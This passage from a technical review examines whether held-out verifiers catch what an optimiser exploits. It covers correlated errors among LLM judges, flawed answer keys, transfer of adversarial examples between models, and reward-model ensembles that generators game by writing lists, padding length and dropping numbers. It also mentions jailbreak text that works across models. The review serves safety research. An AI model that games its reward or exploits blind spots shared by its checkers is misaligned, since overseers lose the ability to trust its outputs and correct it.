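Several of Kohli's judges are now old, but Hossain and colleagues tested three newer ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, and they were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), each from a different developer, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.20. As in the earlier studies, the more accurate group had the more correlated errors.

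Several studies have compared pairs from one developer with pairs from different developers, using the correlation between errors:

| Study and task | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mix of easier exams | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench, most capable models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

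*SynthAVE* is the only paper in which a change of developer makes a clear difference to shared errors, and many of its same-developer pairs differ in little more than their prompts. Choosing a held-out judge from another company therefore seems to provide less independence than people expect.

Models of different capability make more independent errors, but combining them can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better,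 with 71.3% against 68.0%. Littlewood and colleagues warned of the same trade-off in software.

Chen raises another difficulty with all these figures, which is that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose that three models answer four questions and each misses two. In the first case, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different one of the remaining questions. In the second case, a different pair of models misses each of questions 1, 2 and 3, and no model misses question 4. In both cases, any two models miss exactly one question together, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. If a plan has to pass several held-out verifiers, the relevant number is how often they all fail together, which has to be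 measured directly.

Chen did so for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, every model got the same 17 wrong, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. On 63 hard programming problems, which Chen graded by running the programs, all 18 models tested failed the same five. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, every model got the same ten wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually happen to choose the right one. Multiple-choice results may therefore understate how often a whole panel of models would miss a bad plan or program. However, five language models graded the written answers, and they could have made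 shared mistakes too.

### Wrong answer keys

These figures depend on knowing which answers are wrong, and exam keys contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions have some error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or several correct answers. In virology, 57% of the questions the researchers examined were faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU that asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The answer in the key is "destruction of the ozone layer", but the right answer is a sudden reduction in the animals available as food. If two models both give the right answer, they are scored as making the same error.

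Wrong answer keys inflate the measured correlation between models' errors more when the models are more accurate. Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong, that two models are always marked wrong on those questions, and that they err independently on 5% of the others. The correlation between their measured errors (phi) is then 0.36, even though their real mistakes are independent, and wrong keys account for 93% of the questions that both seem to miss. If the models instead err on 30% of the other questions, phi is only 0.07. So wrong keys alone could make errors look more correlated as models improve, a trend that Kim et al., Goel et al. and Hossain et al. all report.

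Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by reversing between 1% and 10% of them at random, and the average correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But they measured this for the open-weight judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly matter. Bad labels can affect the correlation between the leading models far more. If 5% of the RewardBench labels were wrong, three judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues found. Their result could still reflect real shared mistakes, but only an audit of the labels would show whether it does.

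Audits of other tests suggest that the answer key is worth checking when nearly all models give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But the paper says these cases are exceptional and that the key is right for most of the questions that models miss.

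*From Small to Large* (2026) reports 94 medical exam questions that none of 12 models answered correctly according to the key, and on which at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an auditor, rejected the key for 59 of them, and a reviewer instructed to defend the key agreed. Because the auditor is also a language model, it might have made the same mistake as the models whose answers it supported. The researchers released the questions for doctors to check.

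### Tempting options and ambiguous questions

The random matching rates that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline are also too low, because exam writers include wrong options that look right. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the others 12.5% each, two independent models that both answer wrongly will match 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm. CAPA has the same weakness, since its chance term also spreads wrong answers evenly over the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Any agreement above that rate is specific to the pair.

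A wrong answer key makes correct answers look like shared mistakes, whereas a tempting option leads both models to choose a wrong answer. The second case matters to someone who relies on a held-out verifier, because a judge that would choose the same wrong option as the generator will accept it. As with plans that are hard for every world model, the whole overlap matters to this user, so the stricter baseline would understate the risk.

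People disagree about many of the items in Kohli's data. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the 100 people chose the "correct" label. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's answer, so at least some of these errors look like defensible readings.

Kohli's figures for human panels show how much the items themselves contribute to correlated errors. Kohli simulated ten people per item by drawing at random from the item's 100 human labels, so the ten were independent once the item was fixed. They were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, because unclear items led many of them to depart from the majority at once. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the language models on the same datasets.

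Ambiguity can't explain all of the models' correlation, though. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes, which implies a mean phi of about 0.30. They were worth 1.99 votes on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, where the labels don't come from a vote, but the panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs, so wrong labels could strongly affect this estimate. The estimate of two to three votes is more reliable than the 9.1% error rate on unanimous verdicts, because some verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable answers to unclear questions.

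### Forecasts and chance

The highest average correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

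However, the outcome is part of every model's error, and this alone produces a high correlation. If two people independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the questions resolved to yes, both people's errors would be negative on those questions and positive on the rest. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each person's picks is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors would be (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. A figure of 0.77 is therefore hardly evidence of shared mistakes on its own. The human range doesn't help interpret it, because Spiro took that range from an earlier study instead of computing it on the same questions.

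The Metaculus crowd's forecasts provide a better baseline. Their mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the crowd's error were entirely due to unpredictable chance, and each model departed from the crowd independently, the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. The measured correlation is higher, so the models probably departed from the crowd in similar directions. Part of the reason may be that they all lacked the same information, since the crowd could follow the news while the models' prompt contained only each question's title and background. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 points. This bias is the clearest shared mistake in the study, but the correlation doesn't reflect it because correlations ignore averages.

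The résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues collected have a milder form of the same flaw. Each model's error is its rating minus the human rating, so any oddity in a human rating appears in every model's error.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) avoids most of these problems by asking 15 models for rough estimates of quantities, with no options to choose from and no chance events to predict. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates are only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Even models that ignored the question would share errors, because they would all guess too low for huge quantities and too high for tiny ones. But after the researchers removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations between 0.60 and 0.69. The study found no evidence that models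 from the same family had more similar errors than other models.

### From exam results to false accepts

The most useful estimates for a held-out verifier are those least affected by wrong answer keys and ambiguous items. One is the correlation of 0.20 among the five open-weight judges, where mislabeling one pair in 20 would add less than 0.03. Another is the 0.30 implied by Kohli's easy items. Both correlations cover all errors, including rejections of good answers, and come from judging text, so they are only a rough guide to how a robot's world models would behave.

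Correlations of this size still change the warehouse calculation. If A and B each pass a share e of bad plans, and phi is the correlation between their false accepts, then B passes a share e + phi × (1 − e) of the bad plans that A passes. With e at 5%, B's share rises to 24% if phi is 0.20 and to about 34% if phi is 0.30. Of the 500 bad plans that A passed, B would also pass about 120 to 170, instead of the 25 expected if their errors were independent.

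## Adversarial examples that fool models they were not made for

The language-model studies used ordinary exam questions, whereas image-recognition researchers have, since 2013, been searching for inputs that a particular model gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by optimising against a particular model, so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. It transfers if it also fools a second model. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists transfer between models of the same kind, between different kinds of model, and between models that perform different tasks.

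Transfer is close to a direct test of the independence premise. The attacked model acts as the training verifier, and the second model, which the search never queried, acts as the held-out verifier, so separation holds. If independence also held, the second model would do no worse on these inputs than on other inputs altered by the same amount.

The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers the idea that adversarial examples are like bugs in a hastily written program, and objects that different hasty programs would be unlikely to have the same bug. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Knight and Leveson's students did write programs with the same bugs, but it explains why people were surprised that adversarial examples transfer between models.

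### Networks trained on different digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first demonstrated that adversarial examples can fool models they were not made for in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two halves, then trained two networks of different designs on the first half and one network on the second. Each network misread about 2% of ordinary test images. The researchers then altered each test image just enough that a chosen network misread it.

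These minimal changes fooled a network trained on the other half 5% to 8% of the time. Enlarging the same changes by roughly half raised the rate to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

The second network's errors were 8 to 18 times as common on images altered to fool the first network as on images altered with random noise. If the second network had simply been bad at reading altered images, noise would also have caused many errors. The two networks had related weaknesses even though they shared no training images.

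Training both networks on the same half of the data made the overlap much larger. The enlarged changes made for one network then fooled the other at least 96% of the time, even though the two networks had different designs. World models A and B in the warehouse also learned from the same logs.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the test to other kinds of model. They first trained five models with each of five techniques, giving every model its own 10,000 digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which add up weighted pixel values, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks.

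They then trained one model per technique on the full training set and tested whether images made to fool one model also fooled the others. A decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, misread 87% of the images made to fool the logistic regression. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.8% to 38% depending on which model the images had been made for. The comparison is uneven because the changes to images meant to fool the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the others.

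Papernot and colleagues also had the five models vote. Images made to fool the logistic regression still fooled the vote 44% of the time. The panel was not fully held out, because the logistic regression was one of the five voters, but the other four models, built with other techniques, often failed to outvote it.

### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

These experiments used small networks and images of digits, which are easy to classify. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They chose five well-known networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. An untargeted adversarial example succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted one must produce a wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "sea lion" for a photograph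 of a pug.

The table gives the share of altered photographs that fooled a network that had played no part in the search.

| Search worked against | Untargeted: any wrong label | Targeted: the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One other network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four other networks | 94–100% | 11–46% |

Three of the five networks were versions of the ResNet design, but examples made for one ResNet did not reliably transfer better to another ResNet than examples made for a different design did. Examples also transferred to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the targeted images made with one network and 76% of those made with four.

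The result in the second row of the table is a problem for combining an ensemble with a held-out check. Suppose the warehouse planner optimises the average prediction of four world models and the engineers keep a fifth in reserve. A bad plan that scores well on all four should be harder to find. But a mistake shared by four models is more likely to be shared by the fifth, so the reserve model is less likely to catch the bad plans that remain.

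Targeted and untargeted examples are largely the same for a verifier. Two ImageNet networks can mislabel the same photograph differently, because there are 999 wrong labels, but two verifiers that misjudge a bad candidate both accept it. This suggests that the untargeted rates are the better guide for verifiers.

The verifier's criterion for passing a plan also matters. An untargeted attack can succeed by obscuring the evidence for the right answer. If a world model passes every plan in which it detects no sign of a collision, the search only has to hide those signs. If it passes a plan only when it detects the crate arriving undamaged at the dock, the search has to produce false evidence of success, which is more like making a model output a chosen label. Liu and colleagues' two columns may therefore be better read as the ends of a range than as alternatives to choose between.

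These changes were small but visible, averaging about 23 brightness levels out of 255 when made using a single network. Much smaller changes also fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well to other networks.

### How much two models share

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an early explanation of transfer in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave almost like linear models, which respond to each pixel in proportion to its weight, and that this is why adversarial examples transfer between networks with different designs and training sets. If different networks learned similar weights, the same change to an image would shift their outputs in the same direction.

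Liu and colleagues found that this was too simple for large networks. They compared the networks' gradients, which point in the direction where changing the image changes the output fastest. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the most damaging small change for one network was not the most damaging for another. Yet the networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, lined up closely.

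In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) worked out how many adversarial directions two models share. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a change to the image is a step in some direction. The model's loss rises fastest along the gradient, but a step that only partly follows the gradient can also cause an error. Let α be the cosine of the largest angle to the gradient at which a step still raises the loss enough to cause an error. They proved that the largest possible number of such steps at right angles to one another is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of dimensions, so an α of 0.2 allows 25 steps.

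They used this result to build a set of perpendicular changes for each test image, then counted how many fooled one network and how many of those also fooled a second. For two simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, an average of 44 changes per image fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. The changes spanned a continuous region of errors, and a random mixture of them fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time.

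The figure of 25 is specific to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are better suited to pictures, only 15 changes fooled the first, and about two of those also fooled the second. But random mixtures fooled the second network 63% of the time, so a search that reaches even a small shared region can fool a held-out model.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. On average, a step of 1.64 in an adversarial direction crossed one network's boundary, and the other network's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point. Their experiments used changes of size 5, which usually went well past both boundaries. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged changes transferred much better than their minimal ones. By analogy, a bad plan that A rates far above the passing mark may be more likely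 to pass B than one that A barely accepts.

The models' decision boundaries were mostly close together in harmless directions too, such as the direction from one real digit to another. Adversarial training, which trains a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples, moved the boundary only a little. The gap between the models' boundaries grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

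In another experiment, they shifted images of the digit 3 slightly towards the average 7, and images of 7 towards the average 3, without consulting any model. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. They did something similar with the features that models use to classify Android apps as malicious or safe. Changing fewer than ten of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. A malware detector is a verifier with two verdicts, and these two quite different detectors shared a weakness that came from the data.

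Tramèr and colleagues did not conclude that transfer is inevitable. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell images of 3s from 7s. The quadratic model could also use products of pixel values. Both models were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then added two coloured pixels to the centre of every image. The two pixels were either both positive or both negative in 7s, and had opposite signs in 3s. The linear model could not use this clue because neither pixel is informative alone, but the quadratic model could rely on it completely.

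Both models were still easy to fool. Standard adversarial changes fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither change worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. Tramèr and colleagues add that if two models used separate parts of the input, examples made specifically for one would not transfer to the other. Because the clue was artificial, the experiment shows only that transfer can fail, and they left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way.

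### Predictive but fragile features

If models fail together because of their data, they should all be picking up something in it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) suggested what this might be, and devised a way to test their idea, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust is fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use fragile features as readily as robust ones, such as the shape of an ear.

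Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to test whether such features exist in real photographs. Their main experiment had four steps.

1. They trained a standard network on the original pictures.
2. They altered each training picture slightly so that this network assigned it to another class. A picture of a dog, for example, might now count as a cat.
3. They gave the altered picture the new label. To a person, the new training set consisted of dogs labelled "cat" and other plain mistakes.
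4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

When the new labels were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the clean test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled as cats, for instance. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still classified 43.7% of clean pictures correctly.

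This happened because the alterations contained real information. In the harder version, the visible shape in each picture matched the wrong class, so the network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the faint changes. If those changes had exploited quirks of the first network, they would not have helped with clean photographs. They did help, so the faint patterns that made the first network classify a picture as a cat must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

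Transfer follows from this because the fragile patterns are in the data. Separately trained models are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern will mislead every model that relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones most often fooled by examples made for the original network. The theory predicts this result, though five designs is a small sample. Isolation doesn't help because, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, d(x) is high on these inputs for the whole population of normally trained models.

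### Replies to the features explanation

The online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also slightly strengthened visible features of the new class, an effect he called leakage. He trained a linear model that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the randomly labelled pictures, so leakage explains part of that result. When trained on the harder set, it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing, and Goh accepted that fragile features probably explain most of the accuracy there.

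Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the model that produced them, so the second network learns to imitate the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this was the kind of feature transfer they had meant, and that it would not work unless the features were useful on real pictures. Either way, a verifier trained on another model's labels may come to share that model's errors.

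The most important reply for held-out checks is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran searched for changes to images that would fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starts, then tested them on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search. Ordinary targeted examples transferred to this network 52% or 82% of the time, depending on how he limited the size of the change. The examples from his search transferred 0.8% or 1.7% of the time. A new network trained on them also learned nothing useful about clean images. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and pointed out that their failure to transfer strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later took up the distinction, using "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use fragile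 features.

So a model makes some mistakes that other models share and some private ones, which a held-out verifier would catch. Nakkiran found private mistakes only by making his search avoid the mistakes of ten other networks. An ordinary search does not do this, and in his experiments it mostly found shared mistakes. The transfer rates from his ordinary searches also show that targeted transfer, which was rare in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, can be common when the networks have the same design and there are ten labels instead of 1,000. With two labels, a held-out verifier of the same design as the training verifier can differ from it in even fewer ways.

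### When transfer succeeds and fails

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) examines transfer between detectors that, like most verifiers, have to choose between two verdicts. For one type of attack, transfer depended mainly on whether the two detectors shared a backbone, the large network that extracts features from the image. For another, it depended mainly on whether they shared pretraining and training data. Two detectors that seem independent under one type of attack might therefore fail together under another.

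Strengthening the training verifier can also make its remaining mistakes more likely to be shared by other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 image models and found that examples made for adversarially trained models transferred much better than those made for normally trained ones. This fits the features explanation. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on fragile patterns, so an attack has to change features that other models probably use too. Strengthening A should make it accept fewer bad plans, but B may catch a smaller share of the ones A still accepts.

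*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that adversarial changes to an input image transferred between classifiers, but changes to a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, hardly transferred at all. The models had apparently learned similar mappings from images to labels but organised the intermediate steps differently. This offers little reassurance about a held-out check, because a plan has to reach B as an ordinary input, and changes to inputs transfer strongly.

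*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images altered using publicly available models also misled large, closed commercial models, although some attempts failed. The commercial models did not recognise the original and altered versions as the same image, even side by side. But when the researchers asked which one had been manipulated, every model correctly identified it by its visible noise. A second check may therefore work better if it uses a different question from the first. Some text that defeats one language model's safeguards also works on others, though success rates vary widely.

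Adversarial examples do not always transfer. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which studied models that read ballots, reports a transfer rate of only 0.6% between one pair of models. According to the deepfake study, low transfer may just mean that the two models are a poor match. Examples made for a more similar model could still fool the second model easily. A low transfer rate from model A to model B is therefore evidence about that pair and the kind of search used to find the examples, but it doesn't show that B is robust.

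### From altered pixels to plausible candidates

These rates can't be applied directly to a generator, because most of the attacks searched differently. They used gradients to adjust every pixel of an image in the combination that most increased the model's error. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among texts that a language model was already fairly likely to write. It is much less able to reverse fragile patterns, so the correlations between models' errors on ordinary questions may be a better guide than the transfer rates.

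Other generators are more like the attacks. The planner that Tian and colleagues describe doesn't need gradients, but it can adjust its commands continuously over many rounds. Training a language model against a reward model does use gradients, but these change the generator's parameters, and each answer still has to be something the generator can write.

The experiments also count only failures. A small change to a photograph of a dog leaves it a photograph of a dog, so any other label is wrong, but a search in A may return a good plan. Like B's false-accept rate, a transfer rate doesn't measure how often the search returns a bad plan.

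Plausibility does not always help the held-out verifier. Adversarial noise looks strange, and the production models could detect it when asked, but the route through the glass partition looks like any other route to the dock, so B has no odd pattern to detect.

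## Reward models that reward the same bad answers

A language model trained against a reward model mostly writes fluent text, so its bad answers lack the visible noise that reveals an altered photograph. Researchers have trained sets of reward models that differ only in random seed or underlying language model, then checked whether one gives low scores to the bad answers that another rewards. Their results show how different two verifiers must be for using both to help much.

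### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then fine-tune it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

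P(person prefers y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The training formula for reward models uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Two reward models can therefore fit the same choices with very different scores, and the lowest score among several models may mean little. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

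The comparisons also provide little information about answers unlike the ones people compared. Two reward models can rank ordinary test pairs equally well and still give very different scores to an answer twice as long as any in the data. An ensemble is meant to use this disagreement as a warning. Suppose five reward models give a sound answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an off-topic answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.2. The mean favours the off-topic answer, 1.2 to 1.0, because one model badly overrates it. The median favours the sound answer, 1.0 to 0.2, and so does the minimum, 0.9 to 0.1. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean also favours the sound answer, 0.94 to −0.8. But if all five models gave the off-topic answer 5.2, it would score higher under every rule.

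### Twenty-five reward models for one task

Eisenstein's team at Google tested how often that happens. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, the team fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles accurately. For the third task, the reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another, instead of from preferences.

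The 25 models hardly differed on ordinary test data. On average, the largest ones agreed with people on 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers then had one model choose the best of 64 summaries and the others score its choice. Unselected summaries scored 0.67 on average. The model that made the choices scored them 2.88 on average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave them 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35.

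The other models were held-out verifiers in this test. The improvement measured with those that had the same pretraining was 89% of the apparent improvement, and with those that had different pretraining it was 76%. The true improvement could be smaller still, because all 25 models were trained on the same preferences, and a mistake they all shared would raise every score.

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose the same best summary from the 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models that shared a seed. The models with different seeds still gave each other's choices high scores. If two verifiers choose different candidates, that is therefore only weak evidence that one would reject the other's choice.

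This matters to the warehouse engineers if they build both world models by adapting the same video-generating model. A and B would then resemble two reward models with the same pretraining seed, and B would tend to confirm more of A's inflated predictions than a separately pretrained model would.

### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the scores of five reward models and used the result to choose among 64 candidate summaries of each Reddit post. A larger T5 reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the same generator without selection. The chosen summaries won 90% of these comparisons when the five models had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% on average. In the conversation task, with 32 candidates, the win rates were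 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively.

These results use the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. With five pretraining seeds, the four rules had win rates between 88.3% and 90% in the summary comparisons, so the choice of rule mattered little.

The differences were much larger when the researchers trained the generator against the reward models with reinforcement learning. This training penalises the generator for moving away from its original version, and a smaller penalty allows more optimisation. The table shows how the larger T5 model scored the generator's conversation replies after the generator was trained against the smallest reward models.

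| Penalty weight | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty cut the score for the ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds almost to zero, while the score for the ensemble with separate pretraining fell by about a third. With larger reward models, the scores for both kinds of ensemble fell less.

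### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

The researchers read the outputs of generators trained against the 770-million-parameter models and found some odd behaviour that the averages don't show. In the conversation task, the share of replies written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about half after training. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members when each was used alone to train a generator.

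Lists were about as common among the replies people rejected as among those they chose, so a developer who checked the data for a bias towards lists would have found none.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Here, the summaries people preferred were in fact slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and training greatly exaggerated the difference. Preferred responses are commonly longer in other preference datasets too, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which gives this as the reason reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

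In the third task, training for accuracy made the news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. A summary that omits a defendant's age and trial date can't get either wrong. Generators learned to omit such details whether they were trained against any one of the five ensemble members or against the whole ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensemble failed because all its members rewarded these changes. The evidence is strongest for length and missing numbers. Generators trained on two of the members alone shifted less toward lists, but averaging those two members' scores with the other three was not enough to prevent the shift.

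### Why disagreement disappears

Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data, but underestimate it far away. Eisenstein and colleagues think training moves the generator into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

This can defeat even a cautious rule, such as scoring each summary by the models' mean reward minus the standard deviation. Suppose the preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer, and five reward models learned from them that each extra 100 characters is worth 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 points. For a summary 100 characters longer than usual, the mean bonus is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.14. At 400 extra characters, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.57. The models now disagree more, but the mean minus the standard deviation has risen from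 0.86 to 3.43, so the generator still gets a higher score for writing more.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a general account. Suppose that each model's error is c + u, where c is the same for all the models and u is an independent error of its own. For J models,

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u),

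where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Adding more models reduces the effect of u but leaves c untouched, and c does not appear in the disagreement at all.

If five models have no shared error (Var(c) = 0) and the variance of their individual errors, Var(u), is 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of their average error is 0.2. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, disagreement falls to 0.08, but the variance of the average error rises to 1.02. A developer who trusted agreement would choose the second ensemble, even though its average is less accurate.

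Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the common error. Lowering an answer's true quality and raising every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. For example, five scores of 3 could come from an excellent answer or from a poor one that all five models overrate. To tell the two apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption about the errors.

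### A second opinion from the same data

The larger T5 model that judged these experiments was also a held-out verifier. It was more accurate than the models it checked, agreeing with people on 79.5% of Reddit summary pairs. But it was trained on the same preference data, and the researchers worried that its errors might be correlated with those models' errors.

They therefore added a second judge, PaLM 2, another Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data. They prompted it to choose the better of two responses and showed it each pair in both orders so that position could not decide the result. Both judges rated the ensembles above single reward models. But PaLM 2's ratings showed more reward hacking in the generators trained by reinforcement learning, whose win rates fell as they moved further from their starting point.

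This is the result in *Helping or Herding?* that bears most directly on the use of held-out verifiers. The T5 judge's scores were not independent, even though the judge was kept out of training and had greater accuracy. Someone who had used only that judge would have thought the generators were better than PaLM 2's ratings indicated.

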